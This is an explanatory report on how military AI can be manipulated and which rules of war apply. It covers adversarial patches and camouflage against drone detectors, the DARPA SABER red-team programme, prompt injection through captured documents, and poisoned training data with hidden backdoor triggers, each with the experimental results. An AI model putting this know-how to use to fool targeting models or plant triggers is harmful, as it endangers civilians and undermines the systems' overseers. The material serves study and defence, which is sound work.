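# Hacking and adversarial manipulation of military AI: the security risks and the law

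## Military AI, how it can be compromised, and the rules of war that apply

Military AI is software that armed forces use to recognise targets, steer weapons and sort intelligence. Its behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules a programmer wrote. An opponent who wants the system to fail can deceive it by changing what reaches its sensors, corrupt it before delivery, or take control of the weapon it guides. This report calls that opponent the adversary, and the armed force that fields and activates the system the deployer. Manipulation is the technical act of deceiving or corrupting the system. Computer scientists normally call this an attack, but this report uses a different word because "attack" has a specific legal meaning in the law of war.

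### The systems

Target-recognition software searches imagery for things that deserve a human's attention. The best-documented example is the US military's Project Maven. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to help analysts cope with the volume of drone footage, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven's vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each on the operator's screen. People then review the labels.

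Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes a target without more human input. Many weapons now in use automate only part of that sequence, usually the end of the flight. Small drones in Ukraine are an example. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers add a camera and a small computer. The pilot marks a target, and the drone follows its image the rest of the way even if the link drops. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

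Militaries use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for staff work such as summarising reports, answering questions in plain English and drafting possible courses of action for a commander. One example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir built out of the original Maven project. It gathers intelligence feeds onto one map (179 sources in the Middle East in 2024, according to CSIS). Users can pick a detected target, compare the aircraft or missiles in range, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen. The platform's language model tools include one that processes documents users upload and another that lets them build assistants for particular jobs. Until autumn 2026 the model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

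### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began in late February 2026. Within a week, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, acknowledged using a range of AI tools to manage data. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the campaign hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the campaign had used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported his remark and obtained figures showing that usage was about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on one day and that peak daily use had risen more than fortyfold.

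The Pentagon has confirmed Maven's part in the strikes, but Claude's part rests on press reports and expert accounts, and its exact tasks remain unknown. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), relying on a Washington Post report, says Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. That figure counts targets generated, not targets hit. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats Claude's role as something reported. Stanley, in the remarks that Breaking Defense quoted, credited Maven and did not name a model. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a senior official credited Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That fits badly with CSIS's account, in which Anthropic supplied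 Maven's language model and a Pentagon undersecretary complained of depending on a single AI vendor, though Grok may have run elsewhere in the department. Iran's ambassador named both Maven and Claude before the UN Security Council on 24 November, but International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the specific allegations.

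Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets. He told an interviewer that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours, as Stan reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar is selling the product and may be overstating its speed. If his figure is right, a human still decides but has only about 14 seconds per strike to notice that something on the screen is wrong.

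The Pentagon has since dropped Claude. Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute was over permitted uses, and CSIS's account of it mentions no tampering with the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the planned migration. Prensa Libre, carrying a BBC report, said in early October that the department had stopped using the company's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Sankar lists models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

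Maven keeps growing. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) puts the number of users above 100,000.

### How a model learns, and what that exposes

A programmer writes ordinary software as explicit instructions. Nobody writes a target-recognition model that way, because nobody can spell out in code what a truck looks like from every angle and in every light. Engineers start instead with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and with a large set of examples: images $x_i$, each with a correct label $y_i$, such as "truck" or "bus". The network $f_w$ turns each image into a guess. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the guess is, and the training procedure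 nudges all the weights $w$ in whichever direction reduces the average loss over the $n$ examples, again and again, until the guesses are good. A language model learns in much the same way, except that the example is a stretch of text and the label is the word that comes next; further rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions. In symbols, training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

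$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The formula does not refer to trucks as such, so training favours any feature that lowers the loss, including textures and backgrounds that no person would rely on. An adversary who finds those features can alter them. The formula also averages over the examples in the training set, so a low loss does not guarantee that the network will correctly classify an image deliberately made to be unlike them. Because the examples determine the weights, anyone who changes the examples changes the program without editing its code. Mistakes are also harder to repair than in ordinary software, where a programmer can find and rewrite a faulty line, because a network's mistake is spread across its weights. Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, stated that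 no method then existed to verify that a neural network would perform as requested. Researchers can now explain parts of what happens inside a network, but they still cannot certify a large one against every possible input. Language models have a further weakness because they receive the operator's orders and the document under analysis as one run of text. Only training, not any hard barrier in the software, teaches them which to obey.

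### What an adversary has to reach

The most useful way to classify manipulations is by the access an attacker needs, because that largely determines who can attempt them, when, and what a defender should protect.

The least demanding kind of attack changes only the scene in front of the sensor. An adversary can paint a roof, hang a printed panel or emit a signal without a password or any contact with the deployer's network. An object, image or signal designed to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial input. Researchers have produced printed patterns that hide objects from detectors or change the label the detectors assign. Camouflage is a precursor that works on human eyes, whereas an adversarial input may look garish to a person and still work on the model.

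Other manipulations begin long before any fighting, in the training data or the supply chain. Data poisoning means tampering with training examples so that the finished model behaves wrongly. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until the model encounters a trigger chosen in advance. The adversary needs a way into a dataset, a labelling contractor, a supplier or a model that the deployer downloads. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in staff or facilities to evaluate them. Adding vendors reduces dependence on any one of them, but it also creates more places where an adversary could tamper with a system.

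An adversary can attack a language model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads in the hope that it will follow them. The adversary does not need to break into the system if the deployer's own analysts feed it the material. Intelligence staff are bound to do this, because their work includes reading what the enemy writes. Captured files, intercepted messages and public web pages can all carry hidden instructions.

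The last target is the control link between a weapon and its operator. Jamming blocks the link, while hijacking uses electronic or cyber means to take control of the weapon or vehicle away from the operator. Neither requires knowledge of machine learning. AI also does not remove the older problem of cyber vulnerabilities in weapons. Vignard cites a 2014 review in which the Pentagon's testing office found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system it had tested, and adds that a flaw in shared software recurs in every weapon of the same class.

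Reducing exposure to one of these routes of attack can increase exposure to another. A drone that finishes its flight using its own camera relies less on a radio link, so jamming matters less. But it relies more on what the camera sees, which people on the ground can change. Whether the drone is safer overall depends on whether the local enemy is better at jamming radio links or deceiving cameras.

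### Manipulation and ordinary error

Military AI can also fail without interference from an adversary. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives a death toll of at least 175 and describes a US "targeting error"; a UN mission counted 157 dead. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that an internal Pentagon inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. However, the inquiry remains unpublished and AI's role is unresolved.

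None of those causes involves an adversary, so none is manipulation, which requires someone to deliberately act to make the system fail. A database can become outdated through neglect alone. "Error" here describes the technical cause and does not settle whether the strike was lawful. The UN mission saw grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

Error and manipulation can look identical from the outside. Suppose a record lists a school as a barracks. Whether a clerk forgot to update it or an enemy agent altered it, the system shows the same yellow box and makes the same recommendation. Only evidence about where the data came from and who handled it can distinguish the two cases. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer to the machine, and an operator who does so will accept planted errors as well as honest ones.

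### The rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever technology the parties use. Its main rules on attacks and protecting civilians are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

| Term | AP I article | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 49(1) | An act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. |
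| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the military side of each pair. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2) | Nobody may launch an attack that they can expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. |
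| Feasible precautions | 57(2), 58 | Attackers must do what is practically possible in the circumstances to verify targets and limit civilian harm. Defenders must do the same to shield civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. |
| Constant care | 57(1) | In every military operation, not only in attacks, forces must take constant care to spare civilians. |

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, not on how many people died, so false information from a compromised AI system directly affects the legal judgement of a commander's decision. Most of the rules also apply only to attacks, and corrupting a dataset harms nobody at the moment it happens. The definition of "attack" in Article 49 and the broader duty of constant care therefore matter more here than they would for a bomb.

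More than 170 states have joined AP I, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. The treaty itself therefore did not bind the United States or Iran in the 2026 war.

Customary law fills much of the gap because it binds states that never joined the treaty containing the same rule. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary IHL counted distinction, proportionality, precautions and constant care among such rules. The US government criticised the study's method, but the Pentagon's own Law of War Manual requires distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Lawyers still dispute whether custom obliges a state to review the legality of new weapons,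 as Article 36 of AP I does, and how much constant care requires of a force that is not carrying out an attack.

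## Visual patterns that make a targeting model misidentify objects

Research on adversarial inputs began with image files. By 2014, researchers had shown that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel it with high confidence. Later work moved from image files to physical objects, using printed panels, clothing and paint.

An adversarial input can make a model miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that is not there. Recent experiments on aerial images have mostly tested hiding objects. False labels may matter more to civilians, because a bus that the software labels as a missile launcher becomes a candidate for a strike.

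### How small changes add up

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An adversary does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for the change to the image, with one number for each pixel. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of those numbers in absolute value, so the constraint means that no pixel can change by more than $\varepsilon$.

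A very simple model shows why a tiny $\varepsilon$ can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.05. The adversary darkens a pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and brightens it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Every one of those changes pushes the score down, and together they move it by

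$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000}|w_j| \;=\; 0.01\times 10{,}000\times 0.05 \;=\; 5$$

A shift of 0.01 is between two and three steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, too small for anyone to notice. If the score started at 3 and the model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the probability it assigns to a truck drops from 95% to 12%.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative shifts mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.05, random shifts of 0.01 typically move the score by about $0.01\times0.05\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.05$, a hundredth of the deliberate pattern's effect. A detector can therefore cope well with grain, rain and poor compression and still fail on a deliberate pattern, so passing a noise test is very weak evidence of how it would perform against an adversary.

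Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 that a neural network, although nonlinear, behaves roughly linearly over small changes to its input. The gradient, which measures how much the loss responds to each pixel, takes the place of the weights in the example.

An adversary on the ground cannot adjust individual pixels in someone else's camera, so they use a physical pattern instead. Its designer can change the colours as strongly as a printer allows, but only within a patch that fits on a roof or a jacket.

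### From the screen to the physical world

A pattern that works in one image file tends to fail once somebody prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle. The standard remedy is to optimise for the average over many viewing conditions:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $t$ stands for one randomly drawn set of conditions, such as distance, angle, lighting and the colours a printer can reproduce. Applying $t$ to the scene and the pattern gives the picture a camera would take under those conditions. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over those draws. A detail that helps from only one angle adds little to the average, so the optimisation tends to produce features that work in most views. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

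In 2018, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok showed that a physical object can make an image classifier produce a label chosen by the object's designer. A widely used classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and "turtle" in two. The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had full access to the classifier, the turtle was close to the camera, and the classifier only had to name the main object in the picture, whereas a detector on a drone has to find small objects in a wide scene.

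More recent work shows how much the averaging contributes. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide people from drones. In rendered images, the pattern hid the wearer from the detector it was designed against 93% of the time. The figure was 59% when they designed the pattern without simulating changes of scale.

A pattern that has to work across many conditions works less well in any one of them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns for vehicle roofs against a model that labels every pixel of an image. A pattern fitted to a single image made the model stop recognising 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. When one pattern had to serve every vehicle, altitude and placement, that share fell to 6.5%. Pictures in which a model misses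 a whole vehicle often come from patterns fitted to one image, but an adversary who has to print the panel before the drone arrives cannot fit it to the image the drone will take.

Both formulas also require the model's weights, which no deployer publishes. An adversary without them can design the pattern on a substitute model, and it often fools the target model too. Researchers call this transfer. It happens because models that learn the same task from similar photographs tend to rely on similar features, and because many developers start from the same public models.

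But the results vary widely. The clothing that Yan and colleagues designed against one detector hid the wearer from seven others between 40% and 96% of the time. When they designed it against YOLOv8 instead, the range was 14% to 79%, with the lowest figure for YOLOv9, a model from the same broad family. An adversary who cannot test the pattern on the deployer's own model does not know what success rate to expect.

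### Recent tests on people and vehicles

Researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute, tried to make an adversarial pattern that resembles ordinary splinter camouflage. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), presented at a military communications conference in Bath, they fixed a small palette of colours and let the computer rearrange only the shapes. They put the pattern on the clothes of computer-generated people and measured the detector's average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding people without raising false alarms. The detector scored 0.70 on a random pattern and 0.26 on the optimised pattern with the same night-time colours and coverage. The arrangement of the shapes therefore accounts for the difference.

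The pattern also lowered the scores of other detectors by 0.37 on average, although the least affected lost only 0.18. Repainting the same shapes in another palette removed most of the effect, which is a weakness because mud, fading and evening light all change the colours of a real uniform. The researchers did not print the pattern on cloth, and they say they make no claim of physical stealth.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, worked with real cars. They had full access to an older detector, YOLOv3, which they had further trained on overhead pictures of cars. In digital tests, an optimised pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so merely covering the roof accounted for about seven-tenths of the drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised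 design. The detector's confidence scores are better evidence for that claim, since the optimised pattern lowered confidence by 73% and the random one by 29%.

In the physical tests, cameras filmed cars with printed patterns from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's average confidence in cars with a pattern on the roof was between 20% and 75% of its usual level. That is a large effect, but the averages do not measure how often the detector missed a car entirely. The table with these results also credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. Purely digital tests may not predict which patterns work best in practice. Strips laid around the car lowered confidence more than a roof pattern in digital tests but less on film, probably because small placement errors make them less effective.

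Shrestha and colleagues report the results least favourable to the adversary. They placed optimised patterns on the roofs of vehicles in a flight simulator, tested them on a range of models, and compared every result with that of an ordinary, unoptimised marking of the same size. Some models that label individual pixels were vulnerable. The four detectors, which draw boxes around objects as Maven does, were barely affected. The optimised patterns made them lose between 3% and 7% of vehicles, while the ordinary markings made them lose between 1% and 5%.

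The camera's distance and angle affected the pattern's success more than lighting did. On one of the pixel-labelling models, with the camera looking almost straight down, the pattern succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was tilted more than 60 degrees from the vertical. The pattern worked less often from higher up because its fine detail blurs together when too few pixels cover the vehicle. A longer lens would restore that detail, so a better camera could make a drone easier to deceive from high altitude.

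Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that matched the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 usable trials succeeded. The highest true success rate $p$ that fits this outcome at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{21}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 13.3\%$$

The simulation had predicted 12.1%, just inside the limit. The trial therefore did not show that the pattern works outside the simulation, but it was too small to rule out that it does.

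Another test on scale models had the opposite result. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage, projected onto 3D-printed scenes with vehicles 18 centimetres long, evaded the detector in every trial, though again there were few trials. Scale models are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used them, with cars at 1:24 scale. Scale models are cheap and easy to photograph from every side, but they leave out haze, vibration, dirt and the way full-size paint reflects the sun.

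### SABER and the battlefield claim

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set up a programme to find out whether such manipulations work in the field. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risk to AI systems on the battlefield therefore remains largely unknown. The page is undated, but the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), said the same to prospective contractors in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

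The claim fits the public record. The 2026 experiments used rendered people, simulated vehicles, toy cars and a few cooperative drivers, and none involved a fielded military system. However, an agency launching a test programme has some reason to stress how little anyone knows, and it would not advertise a classified demonstration.

DARPA's 2025 call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers usually assume that they have the model's weights and full control over its input. In the field, the camera and the target move, the light changes, and somebody has to put the pattern in place. DARPA therefore calls the published success rates an upper bound that real operations may not reach. That is reasonable for a printed pattern alone, but less convincing for an adversary who combines methods,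 for example by stealing the model's weights through a network intrusion and then designing the pattern against the actual model. Bastian's slides state that no one had yet combined physical, cyber and electronic methods in this way.

Ordinary acceptance tests don't show whether visual patterns can deceive a targeting model. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian software research into defence, notes that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave when an adversary is present. It cites GARD, an earlier DARPA programme that developed ways to evaluate vision models against deliberate deception.

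SABER uses a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems to find weaknesses. Contractors build the tools, developers of existing military systems supply the vehicles, and a government team runs the exercises. Its members can alter the surroundings, interfere with sensors or break into the computers that store data and train the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on everything connected to it.

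The first exercise uses a self-driving off-road vehicle that is likely to carry cameras, thermal imaging, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed. The second exercise uses a small helicopter-style drone with cameras and perhaps a thermal sensor, and the red team tries to make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough. DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider several.

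Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week. The call for bids says that the red team will receive no passwords, model weights or planted flaws beforehand. Later answers to bidders say that the experiments will vary how much the team knows, from full access to almost none. Comparing those conditions would show how much keeping a model secret protects its deployer, a question the published experiments on transfer cannot settle.

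DARPA scores the red team with a formula that counts speed and cost as well as damage:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under manipulation. $T$ and $C$ are the time and money the red team spent, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the $\theta$ values set how much each counts. With equal weights, a method that leaves the vehicle at 60% of its normal speed and uses half the maximum time and money scores about 1.9. A method that stops the vehicle but uses the maximum time and money scores 1.5. The formula suits a battlefield, where a cheap panel that soldiers can put up in minutes may be worth more than a perfect one that takes a month to make. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting level by the end of each exercise.

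No results are public yet because the contracts are recent. DARPA published the call for bids in March 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems ($3.9 million) and Lockheed Martin ($4.7 million) received contracts in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical techniques. If the 24-month programme began with the February contracts, the ground exercise would run into early 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. Even then, the public may not learn much, because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The programme does not include improving the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers.

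### Decoys and tyres in Ukraine

Deception has been common in the war in Ukraine, but there is no confirmed case there of a computed pattern defeating a targeting model. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, which Ukrainian officials said had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones reportedly spotted the decoys and passed on their locations. The decoys were meant to look real to whoever was watching, and nothing in the report suggests that they exploited a flaw in a model.

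Russian air bases provide a closer comparison. Satellite images from 2023 show outlines of bombers painted on the ground at Engels air base, and real bombers there with car tyres spread over their wings. At the time, a NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones and that nobody knew whether they would help. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a more specific explanation, saying that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

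Moore's remark confirms that the US military regards tyres as a problem for vision models in general, but it does not establish that they caused any missile or drone to miss a bomber. Ukrainian footage of the June 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases shows drones reaching aircraft that had tyres on them. This is weak evidence that the tyres are ineffective, because Ukraine's security service said human operators guided the drones and software took over on some that lost their signal.

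Unlike the patterns in the experiments, tyres can be placed on an aircraft without a model or a formula. They cover familiar edges and make the aircraft look different from the pictures in the training set. Woo and Lee's random roof pattern suggests that such crude methods deserve attention, because it caused most of the drop in average precision without any optimisation. For an air force that already has old tyres, a computed pattern would have to work much better to justify the extra effort.

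### Defences

Adversarial training, the best-studied defence, adds manipulated images to the training process. In the notation of the training formula, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The developer has to search for a harmful change at every step, so training takes several times as long. The model also usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images. On a standard set of small photographs, a model that Madry and colleagues trained this way in 2018 labelled 87% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95% for a conventional model. It labelled about 46% of manipulated images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues raised that figure to about 74% in 2024, using far more computing power. This method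 protects mainly against the kind of change included in training, so training on faint changes across a whole image does not prepare a model for a bright panel on a roof.

Certified robustness replaces practice with a mathematical guarantee. In one version, randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ under noise of strength $\sigma$, then no change smaller than

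$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel shifts. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the guarantee reaches $r\approx0.58$. The change in the truck example, 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels, has a size of 1, so the guarantee would not cover it. A patch on just 1% of that image could reach a size of 10. The voting is slow too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved this guarantee in 2019, used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which is far too many for a small drone in flight.

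Other certificates are designed specifically for patches. The software might cover each part of an image in turn and check whether the model's answer stays the same. These guarantees hold only for patches up to a fixed size, so they offer little protection against a patterned uniform that covers most of a person.

A developer can also look for suspicious patches and remove them before the detector runs. Woo and Lee suggest checking consecutive video frames, since a pattern may make the detector's confidence jump oddly as the camera moves. Software that searches for busy, high-contrast areas suits the garish patterns of early research. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that it would be less effective against patterns designed for real printers, because those patterns have less fine detail, but they did not test any defence. They add that such tests need an ordinary marking for comparison, because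 otherwise a defence may get credit for correcting an error that any object on the roof would have caused.

Combining sensors makes a targeting model harder to fool, because paint that fools a camera may not affect radar or hide an engine's heat. Some risk remains, since researchers have also made clothing that fools thermal detectors. Extra sensors also add weight, power use and cost, which are most limiting for a cheap drone.

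The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the software combines the readings. Suppose a pattern makes the camera model miss a truck 60% of the time, while the thermal model misses it 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the truck only 6% of the time. If both must agree, it misses the truck 64% of the time, which is worse than the camera alone. A commander still has good reason to require agreement before a strike, because acting on a detection by either sensor lets through the false alarms of both and puts civilians at greater risk.

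Human review has a similar gap. An analyst who looks at a box on the screen may well notice that the "launcher" is a bus with a strange panel on its roof. But if a pattern hides a launcher, there is no box to review, and the analyst would have to search the raw imagery, which is the work Maven is meant to avoid. Sankar's figure of about 14 seconds per strike also leaves little time for review. If a drone loses its radio link and finishes its flight using its own camera, no human reviews its targeting during those last seconds.

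## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An adversarial input exploits features that a model picked up by accident during training. An adversary who can tamper with the training data can instead teach the model a weakness of their choosing. The crudest method is to swap labels, for instance by marking tanks as cars, which makes the model less accurate. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a printed pattern or an odd phrase.

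### How a model learns a trigger

To plant a backdoor in a vision model, the adversary takes some of the training images, adds the same small pattern $p$ to each, and changes their labels to a target label $y^*$. Let $C$ be the untouched examples and $P$ the altered ones. Training now looks for weights that make this quantity small:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i\in C}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i\in P}\ell\big(f_w(x_i\oplus p),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

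The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the pattern onto the image. The pattern looks the same each time and always comes with the same label, so a rule that links the two removes most of the error in the second sum at once. Learning this rule is easier than memorising every altered picture. The rule does not increase the first sum, because the untouched images do not contain the pattern. A large network has room for both the normal task and the extra rule.

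In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign model that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a yellow square on it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reproduces this well-known example (Smith and Ingram, 2025).

An adversary with a working backdoor does not need the model's weights or a substitute model to design the pattern that triggers it. They can choose a bold, simple shape that is easy to print, because the model learns to respond to whatever pattern they put in the training data. But they need access to that data, perhaps years before the model is used in combat.

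### Why acceptance tests miss it

Armed forces can test a model's accuracy on images that its developers kept out of training. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 scenes and the test uses 5,000 random scenes. The probability that the test includes the trigger at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx 39\%$$

Testers would need about 30,000 scenes to raise that probability to 95%. Even then they might learn nothing, because one wrong answer in 5,000 lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points and looks like an ordinary mistake.

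Testers have no chance of catching the backdoor if the trigger never appears in the test set, however many images they use. This is the more realistic case, since an adversary can invent a pattern that doesn't exist anywhere until they print it. Test images from the same poisoned source can mislead testers, because they carry the trigger together with the adversary's label, so testers would count the backdoor's output as correct.

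### A test on military vehicles

Most research on poisoning images concerns classifiers, and far less has been done on object detectors. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested such detectors for military use. They had trouble finding military images, so they built their own dataset, MilCivVeh, from public sources. It contains 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

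The researchers adapted BadDet, a 2022 method. They pasted a colourful, slightly transparent square into the corner of training images and changed the labels to "military truck". They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and added the square to every test image to see how often the detectors reported a truck that was not there.

They repeated the test with squares from 10 to 50 pixels wide, on images they generally scaled to 320 by 320 pixels. The ranges below cover all those sizes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or mislabels them.

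| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Success rate with the square | F1 score on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

This attack would be of little use to an adversary. The manipulation rarely worked when 20% of the images were poisoned. At 40%, it worked about half the time at best, but the detectors became so bad at ordinary images that a simple test on correctly labelled pictures would have exposed the problem.

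The square may not have caused the errors, because the detectors also labelled objects as trucks in images without it, often at a similar or higher rate. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels were probably the main cause. If so, the experiment made the detectors worse without creating a proper backdoor. The small size of MilCivVeh may partly explain this result, since the original BadDet study reported success rates of 49% and 76% on two larger civilian datasets with 30% of the images poisoned.

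Liezenga and colleagues consider a physical pattern the realistic option against armed forces. Many published methods require the adversary to add faint noise to an image just before the model processes it, which would mean breaking into the deployer's cameras or data links. The researchers think military cybersecurity makes such a break-in improbable. Testing would reveal poisoning that makes the model fail on a whole class of objects without any trigger. A patterned panel on a tank or a building avoids both problems.

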